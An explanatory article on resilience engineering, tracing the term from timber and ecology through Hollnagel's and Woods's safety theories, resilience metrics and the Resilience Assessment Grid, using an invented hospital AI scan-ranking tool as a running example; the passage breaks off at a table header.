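# Resilience engineering and what "resilience" means for AI systems

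## What resilience engineering is and where it came from

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how organizations and technical systems adjust their functioning to cope with change, disturbance and surprise. A disturbance is an event or change, foreseen or not, that threatens normal functioning, such as a failed pump, a storm or a sudden rush of patients. The field took shape in the early 2000s among researchers studying high-hazard work such as aviation and nuclear power. They argued that this work stays safe largely because people keep adjusting to conditions that no plan fully described, and that a safety programme based only on accidents misses most of these adjustments. In *Resilience Engineering*, Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) review the field's first twenty years and trace its spread into healthcare, shipping, critical infrastructure and the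 preparedness of whole societies.

The word "resilience" is much older than the field, and people still use its older meanings. Much of the later disagreement about what a resilient system is comes from those meanings.

### From timber to ecosystems

"Resilience" comes from the Latin verb *resilire*, to leap or rebound. In *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, Alexander (2013) traced the first known scientific use in English to a passage on echoes in Francis Bacon's natural history of 1625, and judged that "to bounce back" remained the core meaning until the twentieth century. He dated the first serious use in mechanics to 1858, when the Scottish engineer William Rankine applied the word to steel beams. That date is probably too late, since Fordham, in *The History of the Theory of Structures*, credited Thomas Young's lectures of 1807, and there is a clear case from the following decade.

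Tredgold's *On the transverse strength and resilience of timber*, from March 1818, reported experiments in which a weight fell on small wooden beams laid across supports thirty inches apart. A seven-pound weight falling four feet broke one piece of oak. The same blow had no effect on a piece of larch, which bent by about an inch but held when the weight fell six feet. The sample was tiny, and a narrower piece of larch broke at four and a half feet, but Tredgold concluded that larch surpassed oak in "the power of resisting a body in motion (called resilience)". Resilience in this sense is a property of a piece of material under one kind of load, which a simple test can reveal.

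The word "resilience" gained a second meaning in ecology. C. S. Holling, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia, made the word prominent in his field, though Alexander notes that he was not the first ecologist to use it. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished two properties that his colleagues had treated as one. Holling defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance; the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among the system's parts.

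Holling illustrated the difference between stability and resilience with a bowl that has a slice cut out of one side. The position of a ball in the bowl represents the current state of the system, such as the numbers of a predator and its prey, and the bottom of the bowl is the equilibrium. If the ball rolls over the cut edge, one of the species dies out. Holling called the region from which the ball still rolls back to the bottom a "domain of attraction". Measures of stability describe the bowl near the bottom, such as how steep the sides are. He proposed two other measures for resilience. The first is the area of the domain, which affects how likely a chance shift is to carry the system out of it. The second is the height of the rim's lowest point above the equilibrium, which shows how much the forces at work would have to change before every path led to extinction.

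Stability and resilience can conflict. Holling's example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada, which had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was very rare in between. Each outbreak killed the mature balsam fir and spared most of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise have crowded out. Budworm numbers were highly unstable, and Holling argued that this instability kept the forest community going.

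The annual trout catch in Lake Michigan fluctuated around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years, and then collapsed. By the 1950s the trout were nearly extinct. The likely trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the Great Lakes after a canal was built. Holling thought heavy fishing had already worn away the system's resilience without any obvious sign of trouble, and that something else would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. If he was right, a long period of steady output is weak evidence that a system is resilient.

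Resilience can also be unwelcome. Holling described cattle ranges in the western United States where shrubs and trees grew large and dense enough to use up the moisture, which kept the grass from returning even after the cattle had gone. This scrubland is resilient by his definition, even if ranchers would rather have grass.

Ecologists later called the first property "engineering resilience" and the second "ecological resilience". Despite its name, resilience engineering is not the study of engineering resilience. *Resilience Engineering*, an undated page on the field's history by Hollnagel, one of its founders, explains both terms and traces the word's use in psychology, where it described children who withstand stress, and in business, where it described firms that reinvent themselves. The idea closest to the later safety work appears near the end of Holling's paper. Holling wrote that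 a manager who thinks in terms of resilience does not need to predict the future precisely, but does need the capacity to devise systems that can absorb events in whatever unexpected form they come.

### Why safety researchers took up the word

The preface to *Safety-II in Practice* traces the first noted use of "resilience engineering" to a presentation the safety researcher David Woods gave in 2000 for NASA, which was rethinking how it managed risky missions after a series of accidents. The first symposium was held in Söderköping, Sweden, on 25–29 October 2004, according to the *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium* (2011). The papers from the 2004 meeting became the field's founding book, *Resilience Engineering*, which Erik Hollnagel, Woods and Nancy Leveson edited in 2006. In review slides also titled *Resilience Engineering*, Evans (2006) counted 21 papers in the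 book, mostly by academics from the United States and Europe, and listed Sweden's civil aviation authority and nuclear power inspectorate as sponsors.

These people came together partly because they were impatient with hindsight. In the book's prologue, *Resilience Engineering Concepts*, Woods and Hollnagel observed that past events usually drive safety work, since companies want to avoid repeating their losses and regulators make new demands after each event. In the opening chapter, *Resilience*, Hollnagel described safety as the sum of the accidents that do not occur. Research usually asked why accidents happened, but he argued that safety research should try to explain the ones that didn't. He also noted that researchers had learned a great deal about how accidents happen but had not made comparable progress in assessing and reducing risk.

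Resilience engineering also criticized reliance on lists of known hazards. In a conventional probabilistic assessment, analysts list the ways a system might fail, estimate how likely each one is, and allocate effort accordingly. This method is useful only for failures that somebody has thought of. *Proceedings of the second resilience engineering symposium* (Hollnagel and Rigaud, 2006) contrasted this approach, and the tabulation of errors, with helping organizations under constant pressure to produce and save money revise their models of risk as they go and move resources before trouble arrives.

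Both complaints rested on a different idea of failure. The 2006 book's description presents failure as a result of the adaptations people must make to cope with a complex world, whereas older approaches treated it as a breakdown or malfunction. These adaptations are always approximate because time and resources are finite, but they are usually good enough.

### Ordinary work and its place in safety

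If people normally adjust how they work, the written procedure is a poor guide to what happens on an ordinary day. Researchers in the field call the work that managers, designers and rule-writers have in mind "work as imagined", and the work people actually do "work as done".

A nurse giving out evening medicines is supposed to take one patient at a time, scan the wristband, check the dose and hand over the tablets. But one patient's wristband is too creased to scan, another patient is asleep, and a third feels sick and needs to eat first. The nurse changes the order, checks the first patient's name and date of birth aloud, and comes back later to the one who is asleep. No one wrote this sequence down, but without it half the ward would get its medicine late. On another evening, working around the scanner in the same way could lead her to give a patient the wrong tablets.

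Baxter's handbook chapter *Resilience Engineering* explains that such gaps arise because work situations are always underspecified, so people have to fill in the missing details. How they do so often depends on a trade-off, central to Hollnagel's account, between efficiency (reaching the goal with the least time and effort) and thoroughness (analysing the situation well enough to be confident of the result). Too much emphasis on efficiency leads to wrong actions, and too much on thoroughness leads to actions that come too late. The trade-off helps explain why a way of working that usually goes right sometimes goes wrong.

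Hollnagel later developed this into a contrast between two approaches to safety. In Safety-I, his name for the traditional approach, safety means that few things go wrong, and the work is to find causes of failure and remove or block them. In Safety-II, safety means that things go right under varying conditions, and the work is to understand how people bring that about. Baxter draws the same contrast without using these labels, pointing out that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a success rate of 9,999 in 10,000, and that traditional safety engineering studies only the one failure.

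Suppose a bus company has one collision in 10,000 trips. A Safety-I investigator examines that trip, finds that the driver was running ahead of the timetable, and recommends a stricter rule on timekeeping. A Safety-II investigator also rides along on uneventful days. She may find that every experienced driver runs a little early on that route to leave time for the crowd outside the school. The stricter rule would then remove a practice that had helped keep the route safe. Someone who examined only the collision could not have known this, because they would not have seen drivers running early on trips that ended safely.

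The example favours Safety-II, but the approach has critics. Herrera and colleagues cite an objection by Haavik and others that nobody can study what goes well without also understanding what goes wrong. The objection is fair, because the bus company needs the collision report to know which of its drivers' habits are dangerous. Herrera and colleagues also cite a warning from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, himself a prominent critic of rule-bound safety management, that praising flexibility can leave front-line operators responsible for safety. Safety-II is easier to defend as a complement to Safety-I than as a rival to it.

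### What the founders meant by "resilience"

Hollnagel changed his definition of resilience several times. His page on the field's history gives the 2006 and 2010 wordings and a later one that had not yet appeared in a book when he wrote the page. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (Hollnagel, 2009) gives another version. The cornerstones are the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate.

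| Version | What a resilient system does | What it has to cope with | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Maintains or regains "a dynamically stable state" | A major mishap, continuous stress, or both | It continues operations |
| 2009 | Adjusts its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances | Disruptions, major mishaps and continuous stresses | It goes on performing as required |
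| 2010 | Adjusts its functioning before, during or after changes and disturbances | Expected and unexpected conditions | It sustains required operations |
| Later | Adjusts its functioning before, during or after events, which now include opportunities | Expected and unexpected conditions | It sustains required operations |

The changes in wording affect how we would judge a hospital that loses its electronic records for a day. Under the 2006 wording, we would naturally check whether the hospital stayed stable or returned to its stable state. Under the 2010 wording, we would check whether patients kept receiving the care they needed, even if staff had to use paper charts, and whether staff had prepared for such a day. Under the latest wording, we would also check whether the hospital used a quiet week to clear a backlog of operations.

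Hollnagel defended the broader definition by arguing that a system that cannot use opportunities is, in the long run, not much better off than one that cannot respond to threats. He also wanted to speak of resilient performance, something a system does, rather than resilience as a quality it has. His stated aim was to eventually separate resilience from safety altogether, which is far from the ideas of 2004. A definition that covers both disturbances and opportunities comes close to describing any well-run organization, and the phrase "required operations" doesn't specify who decides what is required.

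The same 2006 book contained a tighter definition. In their chapter, *Engineering Resilience into Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues objected that the usual definitions were reactive, because they began with an upset and dealt with the recovery. They defined resilience as a system's ability to prevent changing conditions, or adapt to them, to maintain control over a system property, which in their chapter was safety, or risk.

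Unlike Hollnagel's definition, Leveson's cannot be applied until someone has named the property to be kept under control. An airline might get through a staff shortage by stretching its crews' hours so that no flight is cancelled. It would have sustained its operations, so under Hollnagel's 2010 wording it would look resilient unless someone had already included crew rest in what is "required". Under Leveson's definition, with safety as the property, the airline would have to show that it controlled the risk from tired pilots, and running every flight would not show that. Woods later sorted the competing uses of "resilience" into four meanings, but the choice between keeping operations running and keeping a named property under control arises with all four.

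### AI models and AI systems

Any discussion of resilience in artificial intelligence must first specify whether it means the resilience of a model or of a system. An AI model is the trained component, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a question, into an output, such as a score or an answer. Its numerical settings, called parameters, come from training on data. An AI system is the whole arrangement for using a model, including the model itself, the software that gives it inputs and passes on its results, the data it draws on, the people who use it and the procedures they follow.

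Imagine a hospital where a model scores chest X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent ones first. The hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the scores become less accurate. The model's parameters have not changed and contain no sign of the problem. A radiologist notices healthy patients at the top of the list, goes back to reading the images in order of arrival, and calls the supplier, who retrains the model. The system has adjusted its functioning in Hollnagel's sense, but the model did not change until people intervened. Conversely, a model that copes well with blurred or noisy images does not help when the server fails and nobody on duty remembers how to run the queue by hand.

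## Four meanings of resilience, and how they differ from reliability

Someone who calls a hospital resilient after its AI tool broke may mean that the tool was working again by evening, or that patients got their results on time while it was down. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) called resilience "hyper-popular" and grouped its technical uses under four concepts: rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

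Extending the earlier example of a hospital whose AI tool ranks scans by urgency helps to tell them apart. The hospital, its staff and all its numbers are invented.

### Woods's four concepts

Rebound is a return to normal functioning after a disturbance. It is close to what Holling called stability, and Woods's wording also includes a "return to equilibrium". Suppose a software update breaks the ranking at noon. The supplier restores the previous version, and by four o'clock the urgent scans are at the top again. To judge the rebound, the hospital needs to know what "normal" was and when the tool returned to it. Even if the rebound was good, urgent scans taken at one o'clock may have been read late.

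Robustness means maintaining performance under disturbances that designers anticipated. Yu, Rao and colleagues, in *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience of Complex Systems and Networks*, tie it to a well-defined set of disturbances whose frequency and intensity analysts have estimated in advance. The scan tool is robust to blur if it ranks blurred images about as well as sharp ones. It may still rank children's scans badly if its designers tested it only on adults. A claim of robustness is therefore incomplete unless it lists the disturbances it covers.

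Graceful extensibility concerns events that are not on the list. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods defines it as a system's ability "to extend its capacity to adapt when surprise events challenge its boundaries". Its opposite is brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance once events push a system past those boundaries. One night a factory fire sends sixty burned patients to the hospital, many with injuries that the tool has never ranked. Without a plan for this, the radiologists stop using the ranking for these patients, send a colleague to the emergency entrance to decide who needs scanning first, and postpone the routine work. A surprise in this sense is an event that does not fit the plans and assumptions people are working with, so even a fairly common event can be one.

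Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting over many cycles of change. Woods attributes it to a network's architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged and work together. Over five years, the hospital replaces its scanners, the supplier gets a new owner, and the two radiologists who organized the response to the fire retire. If their colleagues never learned what they knew, the hospital has lost the graceful extensibility it showed on the night of the fire.

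In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg applied the four concepts to power grids. He matched robustness with composite poles that survive storms, extensibility with backup generators, rebound with repair crews, and adaptability with microgrids that can support new functions. The extensibility example is debatable. A generator bought in case of blackouts deals with a foreseen disturbance, so it is an example of robustness unless people use it in an unplanned way. He also pointed out that the concepts can conflict. Composite poles are more robust than wooden ones, but they cost more and make rebound harder.

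### Reliability, fault tolerance and graceful degradation

Engineers had precise words for some of these qualities long before "resilience" became popular. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Engineers usually express it as a probability, such as a 99% chance that the scan tool will run for a month without failing. The figure applies only to the stated conditions, so it may not hold for a new scanner or a night with three times the usual number of patients.

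Fault tolerance means continuing to deliver the correct service after a component fails, often because a spare takes over. Suppose the tool runs on two servers, either of which can do the whole job, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given night. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same night is 1 in 10,000. If a faulty update is installed on both servers, their failures are no longer independent, and the second server offers no protection.

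Graceful degradation means losing some function in a controlled, safe way that was planned in advance, instead of failing suddenly. When the tool receives images that it cannot score, it displays a warning and lists the scans in order of arrival. The radiologists lose the ranking, but a false one does not mislead them. Graceful extensibility, by contrast, means bringing in new resources, priorities or ways of working to keep the important function going. A planned fallback can give the staff time to do this.

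A system can have any one of these properties and lack another, as six versions of the invented hospital show.

| Property present | Property absent | What happens at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness | The tool runs for three years without a fault. A new make of scanner arrives, and the ranking becomes little better than chance. |
| Fault tolerance | Robustness | A spare server takes over within seconds of a crash, but it runs the same model and misranks the new scanner's images too. |
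| Robustness | Graceful extensibility | The tool handles every image defect on its designers' list. On the night of the fire, nobody on duty may change the order of the queue. |
| Graceful degradation | Rebound | The tool goes back to order of arrival, as designed, and stays there for six weeks because nobody can repair the ranking. |
| Rebound | Sustained adaptability | The supplier undoes each bad update within an hour, and the next update fails in the same way. |
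| Graceful extensibility | Reliability | The server crashes most weeks, and the staff find a way to cope each time, even with kinds of crash they have not met before. |

The hospital with the unreliable server is more vulnerable than it may appear. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods describes a "fluency law", under which people who adapt well make hard work look easy. The hospital's managers might see few delays and conclude that the server is good enough, or that the department has staff to spare.

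### The resilience triangle

Much of the engineering literature measures resilience by plotting performance over time. Bruneau and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2003, in work on how communities withstand earthquakes. Performance drops when the disturbance strikes and climbs back as repairs proceed. If the drop is sudden and the recovery steady, the gap between normal and actual performance forms a triangle, and its area is the loss of resilience. *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) gives the formula as

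R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

where Q(t) is performance at time t as a percentage of normal, t₀ is the start of the disturbance and t₁ is the end of the recovery. A larger R means a greater loss.

For the scan tool, let Q(t) be the share of urgent scans that the hospital correctly puts first and reads in time, again as a percentage of normal. In a deep disruption, Q falls at once to 60% and recovers in a straight line over 10 hours, so the loss is ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point-hours. In a long disruption, Q falls to 80% and recovers in a straight line over 20 hours, so the loss is ½ × 20 × 20, which is also 200.

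Both disruptions score 200 percentage-point-hours, which is equivalent to losing the service completely for two hours. If the hospital normally handles five urgent scans an hour correctly, and they arrive evenly, each disruption means about ten urgent scans are misranked or read late.

Suppose the hospital sets its safe minimum at 70%. In the deep disruption, Q rises by four points an hour from 60%, so it stays below the minimum for 2.5 hours. In the long disruption, it never goes below 80%. The score doesn't reflect this difference because it adds up the loss regardless of depth. Whether the difference matters depends on why the hospital chose 70%. If every late scan does the same harm, ten late scans are equally bad in both disruptions. If the on-call doctors can catch a few mistakes an hour but not many at once, the deep disruption is worse.

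Other measures read different features off the same curve. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts them into measures of magnitude, duration, area and rate. They rank the two disruptions differently:

| Measure | Deep disruption | Long disruption | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss | 40 points | 20 points | Long |
| Time to full recovery | 10 hours | 20 hours | Deep |
| Speed of recovery | 4 points an hour | 1 point an hour | Deep |
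| Area of loss | 200 percentage-point-hours | 200 percentage-point-hours | Neither |
| Time below 70% | 2.5 hours | None | Long |

Another well-known measure, from 2012, divides the area under the actual curve by the area under the target curve, but it also gives the two disruptions the same score. Over a 24-hour day with a target of 100%, both score 2,200 divided by 2,400, or about 0.92. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a more informative approach, which sets a maximum acceptable loss and recovery time and defines resilience as the probability of staying within both. If the hospital accepts a loss of 30 points and a recovery time of 12 hours, the deep disruption exceeds the limit on loss and the long one exceeds the limit on time. Unlike the triangle, this approach requires the hospital to decide in advance what it will accept.

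Even a perfect record of Q(t) covers only one event. In *Do we practice what we preach?*, Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024) distinguish resilience as an outcome, a process and a capacity. They found that researchers often define it as a capacity and then measure it with a single performance curve from one event. Their example is a flood that the dikes hold back. The pumps behind the dikes never run, so the curve doesn't show their effect, though they may determine the outcome of a worse flood. Halekotte and colleagues recommend using many curves from different disturbances. This is better evidence, but past or simulated disturbances still include only the kinds that somebody has met or imagined.

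They also describe a second approach, which assesses the properties thought to make a system resilient, such as spare equipment or trained staff. A hospital can do this without waiting for a failure, but the result depends on the assumption that those properties will help when something goes wrong.

The curve has another weakness in a case like the scan tool. A blackout is obvious, but nobody can calculate Q(t) for the ranking without finding out which scans were urgent. If the radiologists learn that only days later, the curve can help them review the failure but not respond to it during the night. If they notice the false ranking early and sort the queue themselves, Q may never fall. The triangle then has an area of zero, the same as on a night when nothing went wrong.

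Even people who use such curves often criticize the triangle. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) called it "simplistic and one-size-fits-all", and criticized researchers for mostly using curves as illustrations or drawing them from simulations. It built curves from real weather events and grouped them by shape. Even so, most system-level measures in the energy field are still closely related to the resilience curve, according to *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026).

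### The theory of graceful extensibility

Woods's theory concerns how much capacity a system has left before its performance drops. It assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. From these assumptions he derives ten general statements, which he calls "proto-theorems" because they still need testing. They apply to "units of adaptive behaviour", which can be as small as a radiologist or as large as a department or a whole hospital.

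A unit's finite resources limit how far it can adapt, and because change continues, some events will exceed that limit. Woods calls the range of adaptation a unit still has available its "capacity for maneuver". A unit is saturated when demands have used up that range. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to what current and coming events will need.

Suppose the invented hospital's night team can read at most 30 scans an hour. On a quiet night 18 scans arrive each hour, which leaves room for 12 more. On a busy night 28 arrive, which leaves room for two. The team reads every urgent scan in time on both nights, so Q(t) is 100%. If the tool then fails on either night, the team has to sort the queue by hand, which takes as much work as reading six scans an hour. On the quiet night the team can absorb this extra work. On the busy night its workload rises to the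 equivalent of 34 scans an hour, so it falls behind by four every hour. The performance figures before the failure were the same on both nights, so nobody could have predicted this difference from them.

*Resilience is a Verb* argues more generally that adaptive capacity has to exist before the event that calls on it. The title reflects Woods and Hollnagel's shared view that resilience is something a system does. For Woods, it includes the ability to recognize when a plan no longer fits. A team that checks the evidence and decides to carry on as planned has also used its adaptive capacity.

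No unit can hold enough capacity for everything, so help from neighbouring units is a large part of the theory. The busy radiologists could ask the emergency doctors to read simple limb X-rays for an hour. If that frees enough time for four scans, the radiologists stop falling behind. But this takes up the emergency doctors' time, and they may be busy too. Woods calls it reciprocity when one unit is willing to give up scarce resources now, trusting that the other will return the help later. A hospital that judges each department only by its own waiting times discourages this, because the department that helps will appear to perform worse.

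Several of the remaining statements concern what people can know. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, explain that each unit sees the network from its own position and none has a complete view. Units can improve their picture by comparing perspectives, but they will often misjudge how much capacity they and others have. Woods thinks the usual error is optimism, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them believe.

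The theory also distinguishes the capacity a unit uses for ordinary variation from the extra capacity it needs near its limits. Both draw on finite resources. If the hospital cuts the night team to the number needed on an average night, it becomes more efficient at ordinary work but has less capacity to draw on in an emergency. The theory does not determine how many radiologists the hospital should employ, which depends on how bad a collapse would be and what else the hospital could do with the money.

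### Three ways in which adaptation fails

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, describe three patterns of failure, with illustrations from urban firefighting and crisis management.

Decompensation occurs when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt while disturbances grow and spread. At first the response hides the problem. The busy night team works faster and skips its breaks, and for an hour the delays remain small. Then the team reaches its limit, and the queue grows quickly. A fire commander who waits until the need is certain before asking for more crews faces the same danger, because the crews take time to arrive. Anticipating well reduces the risk, which for the radiologists means they need to call for help while they still appear to be coping.

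Working at cross-purposes means that units adapt in ways that help them locally but harm the whole. When scans come back late, doctors on each ward might start marking all their requests "urgent". This makes sense for any one ward, but once every ward does it, the label no longer helps radiologists find the patients who cannot wait. The harm is more immediate when fire crews on opposite sides of a building direct their hoses towards each other. Such conflicts can arise even when nobody is careless, so preventing them takes coordination between groups and between levels of the organization.

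Getting stuck in outdated behaviour means continuing to rely on a once-successful approach after conditions have changed. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. He argues that NASA, under pressure to keep to its programme, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its boundaries. At the hospital, two years of good rankings could lead the radiologists to explain away the first odd results from a new scanner. Woods recommends revising one's picture of the system before an accident forces the change, partly by studying surprises that people handled well.

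Moerman and colleagues tested the theory on the Fyra V250, a high-speed train meant to link the Netherlands and Belgium. It entered service between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, after years of delay. The operators withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after repeated faults and an incident in which ice caused one train to lose a base plate. The existing service had already ended, and there was no adequate fallback. The researchers coded 430 items from reports, memos and videos, narrowed these to 176, and compared the patterns they found with those the theory predicts.

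Most of the patterns matched. The organizations found and carried out solutions more slowly than problems arose, as in decompensation. Their interests also conflicted. As the railway's owner, the Dutch government wanted high financial returns, but it also demanded punctual trains. Other predicted patterns were missing. The people involved did not recognize anything like capacity for maneuver, and not all of them distinguished between ordinary and extended capacity.

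This is modest support. The researchers chose the Fyra because it had failed, and they did not compare it with a successful introduction, which might show some of the same patterns. They were also sometimes generous in matching evidence to patterns. They counted one pattern about managing the risk of saturation as "observed", although they noted that the evidence reflected traditional risk management and not saturation as the theory describes it. The study shows that the theory can organize the history of a failure, but to show that it can predict one, researchers would have to estimate a system's remaining capacity beforehand and then check whether the estimate was right.

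### Should robustness count as resilience?

Woods lists robustness among the things people call resilience, but in his own work he reserves the word for graceful extensibility, because improving one can damage the other. *Resilience is a Verb* quotes a finding by Carlson and Doyle from 2000 that some systems are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". Woods argues that as organizations make a system faster and more efficient, its average performance improves, but a larger share of its failures become large collapses.

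This could happen with the scan tool. Suppose the hospital lets the tool remove low-scoring scans from the night list. In tests, the tool does this safely for every known type of image, and the team finishes its work sooner. But the radiologists no longer see the removed scans, so they have lost their best chance of noticing when a new scanner produces misleading scores. If the hospital called both the tested filtering and the radiologists' vigilance "resilience", it could report an improvement without noticing this loss.

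Yu and colleagues go further, claiming that in any feedback system, features that protect against some disturbances necessarily create hidden fragility to others. That is a strong claim to carry over from control theory to organizations. For example, a third radiologist on the night shift costs a salary but helps with both known and unknown disturbances. The trade-off is a reason to look for hidden drawbacks whenever someone improves robustness, but it does not prove that every improvement makes a hospital more brittle.

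Yu and colleagues see robustness and resilience as complementary. Robustness may be the more useful idea over hours or days, when analysts know the disturbances and can clearly bound the system. Over decades, the ability to adapt or even become a different kind of system matters more. They also distinguish "specified" resilience, which concerns particular functions and disturbances, from "general" resilience, which also covers unexpected disturbances. Specified resilience is much the same as robustness near a system's normal state, so on this view the word "resilience" can reasonably be used for both.

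Practice also supports the broader usage. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues, 2023) calls resilience an umbrella term for many capacities and cites a review that compared 251 definitions. Most of its sources emphasize recovery, which Woods's preferred meaning leaves out. The framework associated with Bruneau and colleagues names robustness as one of four components of resilience, alongside redundancy, resourcefulness and rapidity. A hospital needs all of these, and grouping them under one term may help it plan for them together.

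Woods is unlikely to stop people from using "resilience" as an umbrella term, but his distinction is still useful as long as they name the capacity they mean. A supplier that tests its scan tool on thousands of blurred images has good grounds for claiming robustness to blur. If it advertises the tool simply as "resilient", a hospital may take that as a promise that the tool will also cope on nights like the one of the factory fire, and the supplier has no evidence for that.

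## How organizations assess and build resilience, and how well it works

An organization's capacity to adapt is hard to see before an emergency. Accident counts do not measure it, because a hospital with few accidents may be well prepared or merely lucky. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) proposed rating an organization on the four abilities he had earlier called cornerstones: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. He later called them "potentials", and he warned in the *RAG* chapter of *Safety-II in Practice* that an organization may have them and still not use them when needed.

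### The four potentials

A response can fail at several points. People have to detect that something has happened, recognize what it is, judge it important enough to act on, know what to do and when, and have the staff and equipment to do it. If the scan tool in the invented hospital breaks at night, a radiologist who notices at once can do little if nobody has shown her how to sort the queue by hand. The response must also last as long as the problem does. *Government Actions and Their Relation to Resilience in Healthcare*, a study of the COVID-19 pandemic in parts of Australia and Canada, gives examples of different kinds of response, including activating a pandemic plan, reorganizing existing services to free hospital capacity, and creating something new, such as a requirement for indoor ventilation.

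Monitoring means watching the organization and its surroundings for changes that could soon affect the work. It depends on leading indicators, which are signs that reliably come before an event. The number of patients waiting for a bed at noon may be a leading indicator of evening crowding. Last month's count of late scans is a lagging indicator, because it is known only after the delays have happened. Hollnagel cautioned that people who do not understand how their organization works tend to choose indicators by loose association or spurious correlation.

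For Hollnagel, learning requires a change in behaviour. A hospital that collects incident reports but carries on as before has probably learned nothing, and if its behaviour changes for the worse, it has learned the wrong lesson. People learn best when they have frequent opportunities, when events are similar, and when they can check that they have learned. Rare disasters meet none of these conditions, which is one of Hollnagel's reasons for studying the much more common occasions when work goes well.

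Anticipating means looking beyond current operations to developments such as new technology, new laws or changing customer needs. Conventional risk assessment covers part of this by listing what could go wrong. Hollnagel wanted organizations to also consider how demands, resources and opportunities might shift. That requires an explicit model of the organization and its environment, and a willingness to take risks when the future is uncertain.

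These abilities depend on one another. Staff cannot respond to a problem that nobody is monitoring for, and they will monitor for the wrong things if they have not learned from earlier problems. In slides from the same year, Hollnagel wrote that a system lacking any one of the four is not resilient, even if it excels at some of the others. The right balance varies by organization. A fire brigade needs to respond well more than it needs to anticipate the distant future, while a sales company may need both equally. Hollnagel thought that every organization works on responding and many on learning, but that fewer keep monitoring, especially after a long quiet period, and very few make a serious effort to anticipate.

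The list of four potentials is a practical proposal, not an empirical finding. Herrera and colleagues point out that Hollnagel attributed it to pragmatic reasoning and later suggested that organizations might also need the potentials to plan, communicate and adapt.

### Four kinds of system

Hollnagel used the same abilities to distinguish four kinds of system. The simplest kind only monitors and responds. Its people act only after a situation has crossed some threshold. This works while events are rare enough for them to finish dealing with one before the next begins. Hollnagel thought such a system might survive for a time, but he did not regard it as really resilient.

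A system that also learns can change what its people look for and what they do. If the scan tool has twice failed after a software update, the hospital might start comparing a sample of the tool's rankings with the radiologists' own judgement on the day of each update. Systems whose environments change more have a greater need to learn.

If the system can also anticipate problems, its people can act before any occur. The hospital might train staff on a manual queue months before it replaces its scanners. This training takes time from patients and may prove unnecessary if the new scanners cause no trouble. Waiting removes that uncertainty but may leave the hospital with a bigger and more expensive problem.

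The most advanced kind of organization anticipates the effects of its own actions. Suppose the hospital hires an assistant to double-check the tool's rankings. The radiologists may look less carefully because they know someone else is checking, and the assistant may assume that the radiologists would catch any serious mistake. A hospital of this kind would consider these reactions, and how it would respond to them, before hiring the assistant.

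Hollnagel gave no test for deciding which kind an organization is. A hospital could anticipate winter influenza years ahead and still only react when its computers fail, so the scheme is more useful for examining single activities than for labelling whole institutions.

### The Resilience Assessment Grid

Hollnagel turned the four potentials into a questionnaire, the Resilience Analysis Grid, which he later renamed the Resilience Assessment Grid. Assessors ask, for example, how long the organization could sustain a response, how anyone knows its indicators are valid, how many years ahead its managers look, and whether it learns from successes as well as failures. *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) divides the work into four phases: assessors define the system and its boundaries, choose and adapt the questions, have people who work in the system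 answer and rate them, and combine the ratings in a chart.

Adapting the questions takes much of the effort. According to *Using the resilience assessment grid*, the original questions were abstract, and Hollnagel never meant people to use them without adapting them. *Measurement of resilience potential* (Chuang, Ou and colleagues, 2020), which Hollnagel co-authored, describes each step in developing a version for hospital emergency departments in Taiwan. The team started from a general version with 64 questions on 39 topics, translated it into Chinese, and compared it with the written policies of three hospitals. This gave them 42 questions.

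Three emergency physicians then rated each question from 0 to 2 for relevance, importance and clarity. The average rating was 1.44, and the physicians often disagreed. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance, was 0.38. After the researchers revised the questions, the average rose to 1.9 and kappa to 0.92. The final version had 38 questions on 32 topics and took about two hours to complete.

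The revision made the questionnaire easier to answer but also narrower. The researchers dropped a question about how far ahead the department looks in its daily work, because the physicians found it unclear and hard to answer. They removed two entire topics, time horizon and the acceptability of risks. Both were part of anticipation, the ability Hollnagel thought organizations neglected most.

Scoring was also difficult. Hollnagel's early version used ratings from "excellent" to "missing", but Chuang and colleagues could not agree on what "excellent" would mean for an emergency department. They used four levels, each tied to a description of what staff do. One question asked whether the department had the resources and people to check its emergency plan routinely. A department scored 4 if staff verified the resources periodically, 3 if they consulted experts occasionally, 2 if they made changes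 only after something had happened, and 1 if they never did. For most questions, two researchers coded the interview answers and settled disagreements with a third.

They tried a nearly final version on a group of four people from one private hospital: the emergency department's director and vice director, a physician and a head nurse.

| Potential | Published score | Lowest-rated topics |
|---|---|---|
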